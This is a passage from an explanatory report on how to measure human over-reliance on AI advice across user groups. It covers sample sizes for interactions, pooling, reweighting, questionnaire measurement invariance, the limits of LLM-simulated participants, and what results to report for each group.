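Detecting the warning's average benefit of 7.5 points would take about 386 people, one-ninth as many. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). The difference between two effects has twice the standard error of their average. If the difference is also half the average effect, it is four times harder to distinguish from noise. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so the study needs 4² = 16 times as many people. In the warning example, the difference is two-thirds of the average effect, so the factor is (2 ÷ 2/3)² = 9.

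The shape of the difference therefore matters a great deal. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions into 12 types, depending partly on whether the effect shrinks, disappears or reverses in the second group. The table applies this to the warning, which always cuts experienced users' over-reliance from 30% to 20%:

| New users' over-reliance | Difference between the effects | People needed in all |
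|---|---|---|
| Falls from 30% to 25% | 5 points | about 3,470 |
| Stays at 30% | 10 points | about 890 |
| Rises from 30% to 40% | 20 points | about 230 |

A developer with a few hundred participants can thus check whether a remedy badly backfires in one group, which would matter most. Testing whether the remedy only works somewhat less well in one group is usually too expensive.

The study with 386 people would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the 5-point difference between new and experienced users. If it did get a significant result in the right direction, the estimate would average about 13 points, a severe case of the exaggeration common in small studies.

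Data Colada also warns against the common shortcut of inferring that two groups differ because an effect is significant in only one of them. Buçinca and colleagues did this with need for cognition. The researcher has to test whether the effect differs between the groups.

A study needs fewer people if it tests everyone both with and without the remedy. If each person's tendency to follow advice is as consistent between the two conditions as within them, about 770 people would be enough, although each would need ten wrong-advice trials instead of five. This design works for a feature that the researcher can switch on and off, such as highlighting, but it works badly for training, because people can't unlearn what they have been taught.

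### Planned comparisons and very small groups

Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a stated hypothesis, from exploratory ones, which look for possible problems. They write that most of the well-known AI evaluations that compare groups are exploratory, because confirmatory ones are hard to design. A confirmatory study of reliance should state the groups, the measure and the smallest difference worth finding before anyone collects data.

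Each extra planned test increases the number of trials needed, which is a good reason to plan two comparisons rather than 20. The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Detecting the difference between 18% and 8% would require 174 trials per group with one test, 211 with two, and about 330 with 20.

The groups should also take part under the same conditions, including pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI. Some offered a flat fee and others added a bonus, often for accuracy, and most didn't explain how they set the amount. If a study pays crowd workers for each correct answer and gives doctors a flat fee, the payment could explain a difference in how carefully the two groups check the AI. Even the same bonus can motivate people differently if it buys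 much more in one country than in another.

Some groups will be too small whatever the plan. Partial pooling is a way to get a more stable estimate for them by combining a group's own result with the average of all the groups:

estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + sampling variance of the group's rate)

Suppose the average over-reliance is 20%, and true rates typically vary between groups by about 5 points. One group follows wrong advice in 4 of 10 independent trials, or 40%. Ten trials provide little evidence, so w is only 0.14 and the pooled estimate is 23%. If the group had followed wrong advice in 80 of 200 trials, also 40%, w would be 0.76 and the estimate 35%.

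Mixed-effects models do this automatically. Barocas and colleagues recommend them for data with several answers from each person and for combinations of traits, but warn that they rely on strong assumptions. The main danger is that the model assumes the groups are similar. If blind users follow 40% of wrong captions because they can't see the pictures, pulling their estimate towards that of sighted users will hide the problem. An evaluator should publish the group's own result next to the pooled one, and avoid pooling groups that have an obvious reason to rely on AI differently.

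### Reweighting a lopsided sample

Even a study that doesn't aim to compare groups may need separate results for them, because its mix of participants may differ from the mix of real users. Suppose experienced users follow 10% of wrong advice and new users follow 30%. In a sample with 90% experienced users, the overall rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%. If half of the product's real users are new, the rate in practice will be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

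Reweighting makes this correction by multiplying each group's rate by its share of the real users:

overall rate = sum over groups of (share of real users × group's rate)

Reweighting corrects the average but can't add information. In a sample of 100 people with one wrong-advice trial each, the estimate for new users comes from only ten people but counts for half of the reweighted result. That result, 20%, would have a margin of error of about 15 points. With 50 people from each group, the margin would be about 8 points.

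If the sample contains no new users, the evaluator has no data on them to reweight. The evaluator knows that experienced users follow 10% of wrong advice, but the rate for new users could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. Any narrower estimate requires an assumption about how new users behave, and adding more experienced participants won't help test it.

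### Whether a questionnaire means the same thing to everyone

Trust questionnaires need a further check before anyone compares groups. Psychologists call it measurement invariance: people in different groups who have the same attitude should give the same answers, apart from chance. A simple model of one answer is:

answer = intercept + loading × trust + noise

The loading is how much the answer to a question rises with each point of trust, and the intercept is the expected answer when trust is zero. Suppose Chinese and American users trust an AI equally, at 3 on some scale, and a question has a loading of 0.8 in both countries. If the intercept is 1.0 in one country and 1.5 in the other, perhaps because of the translation, the average answers will be 3.4 and 3.9. A researcher comparing those averages would wrongly conclude that users in one country trust the AI more.

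Researchers test for invariance in steps, each stricter than the last:

1. The questions fall into the same clusters in each group (configural invariance).
2. The loadings are equal (metric invariance), which allows a comparison of how trust relates to other things.
3. The intercepts are equal too (scalar invariance), which allows a comparison of average trust.
4. The amount of noise is also equal (residual invariance).

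In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a 22-question scale on 1,426 people in China and the United States. They accepted a step if it made the model's fit only slightly worse, lowering one standard fit index by no more than 0.010 and raising another by no more than 0.015. The scale passed every step when they compared men and women. The two countries had equal loadings, but only some of the intercepts matched, so simply comparing the countries' average scores could mislead. They therefore let the mismatched intercepts differ in their model.

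Chien's questionnaire about automation in general failed one step earlier, at the test of equal loadings, until he removed one question. That question had a loading of 0.65 in Taiwan, compared with 0.89 in the United States and 0.79 in Turkey. A different question caused the same failure in his questionnaire about specific systems. Equal loadings make his correlations comparable across countries, but comparing the countries' average trust also requires equal intercepts.

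A questionnaire can even measure something other than what its designers intended. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, gave the most commonly used trust questionnaire to 1,485 people who had watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. Researchers normally add the answers into a single score, but treating trust and distrust as two separate attitudes fitted the answers better. Two groups with the same total score could therefore differ in both trust and distrust.

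Counting what people do avoids most of these problems. But the counts still won't be comparable if one group misunderstands the instructions or a translation makes the task harder.

### Simulated participants

Since real participants are expensive, some researchers use language models in their place. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tested this on the use-or-look-up task from *Rel-A.I.* The human results were 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of five subject areas and three levels of confidence in the wording.

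The most accurate simulation missed these rates by 22.5 points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points, which is worse than the 4.6-point error Wang and Hu calculated for assuming no difference at all. They calculated that repeating the human study with the same number of people would give an error of about 3.5 points. The models also failed in opposite ways, with one never relying on the AI and another using between 86% and 99% of the AI's confident answers. Wang and Hu tested only openly available models with up to 72 billion parameters, so today's best models might do better.

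Simulated users can exaggerate differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer surveys as people with given demographic traits. The models answered as if those traits determined people's opinions. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% among simulated ones. Gaps between groups were two to four times too large, and in an international survey up to 41% of cases showed a split that real people didn't have. More capable models were no better. The study covered opinions, not decisions about whether to follow advice, but a developer who used such simulations to decide which groups to compare would probably find differences almost everywhere.

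Simulations can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), real and simulated customers used an AI shopping assistant. The assistant's success rate with simulated customers differed from its rate with real ones by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Most groups had only about 40 people, and chance variation inflates this measure, so both averages are probably too high. But the groups were similar enough in size that chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the dialects.

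Errors that differ between groups are especially harmful when comparing them. If a simulation puts one group's over-reliance 5 points too high and another's 5 points too low, its average error is zero, but a real gap of 10 points will appear as either 20 points or zero, depending on which group's over-reliance is overstated. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers therefore can't substitute simulated answers for human ones to confirm a finding, even if the simulated answers are accurate on average.

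They favour a correction that uses real participants to measure the simulation's error:

corrected rate = simulated rate in a large sample + (human rate − simulated rate, on cases that both answered)

For instance, simulated new users follow wrong advice in 14% of a large set of trials. On a smaller set that real people also completed, the people followed wrong advice 30% of the time and the simulated users 12%. Adding that 18-point gap to 14% gives a corrected rate of 32%. This correction removes the bias on average, but so far it has only slightly reduced the number of people needed. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones made the results about as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been. With a similar gain, the study of the warning would still need nearly 3,100 people instead of 3,470. The correction also requires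 real people from every group, so it can't make up for a group missing from the study.

Simulated and real participants may also differ in which factors matter most. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 simulated conversations with an experiment on 290 people. The user's personality had the strongest influence on the results in the simulated job negotiations, but among real people, whether the AI revealed its reasoning mattered more. The sample may partly explain this difference, since 265 of the 290 people scored high on agreeableness, leaving little variation in that trait to influence the results.

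A safer use of simulated respondents is to find faults in a study before it starts. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), researchers read the simulated respondents' reasoning to see whether a question might mean different things to different demographic groups. Real people then answer the improved version. Fixing a possible misunderstanding takes little effort, even if no real person would have misread the question. Even if the simulation reveals none, the question still needs a trial with real people from each group.

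### What to report for each group

A useful report gives each group's accuracy without AI, its over-reliance and its under-reliance, all with uncertainty intervals. It should also state how often the AI was wrong in the test and in normal use, and each group's share of real users, so that readers can reweight the results for their own staff or customers.

The table below shows invented results for 100 new and 100 experienced users. Each user judged 20 cases with two possible answers, first alone and then with advice that was wrong in half of the cases. Both reliance rates count only the cases where the user's first answer differed from the advice. The 95% intervals assume a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers.

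New users gave up right answers three times as often as experienced users. But experienced users kept half of their wrong answers when the AI had corrected them. In signal detection terms, experienced users were somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong (a d′ of 1.3 against 0.9) and much less willing to follow either.

| | New users | Experienced users | Difference (new minus experienced) |
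|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | |
| Accuracy without AI | 60% (55 to 65) | 80% (76 to 84) | −20 points (−26 to −14) |
| Right first answers that met wrong advice | 600 | 800 | |
| Over-reliance | 30% (25 to 35) | 10% (7 to 13) | +20 points (14 to 26) |
| Wrong first answers that met right advice | 400 | 200 | |
| Under-reliance | 35% (29 to 41) | 50% (42 to 58) | −15 points (−25 to −5) |
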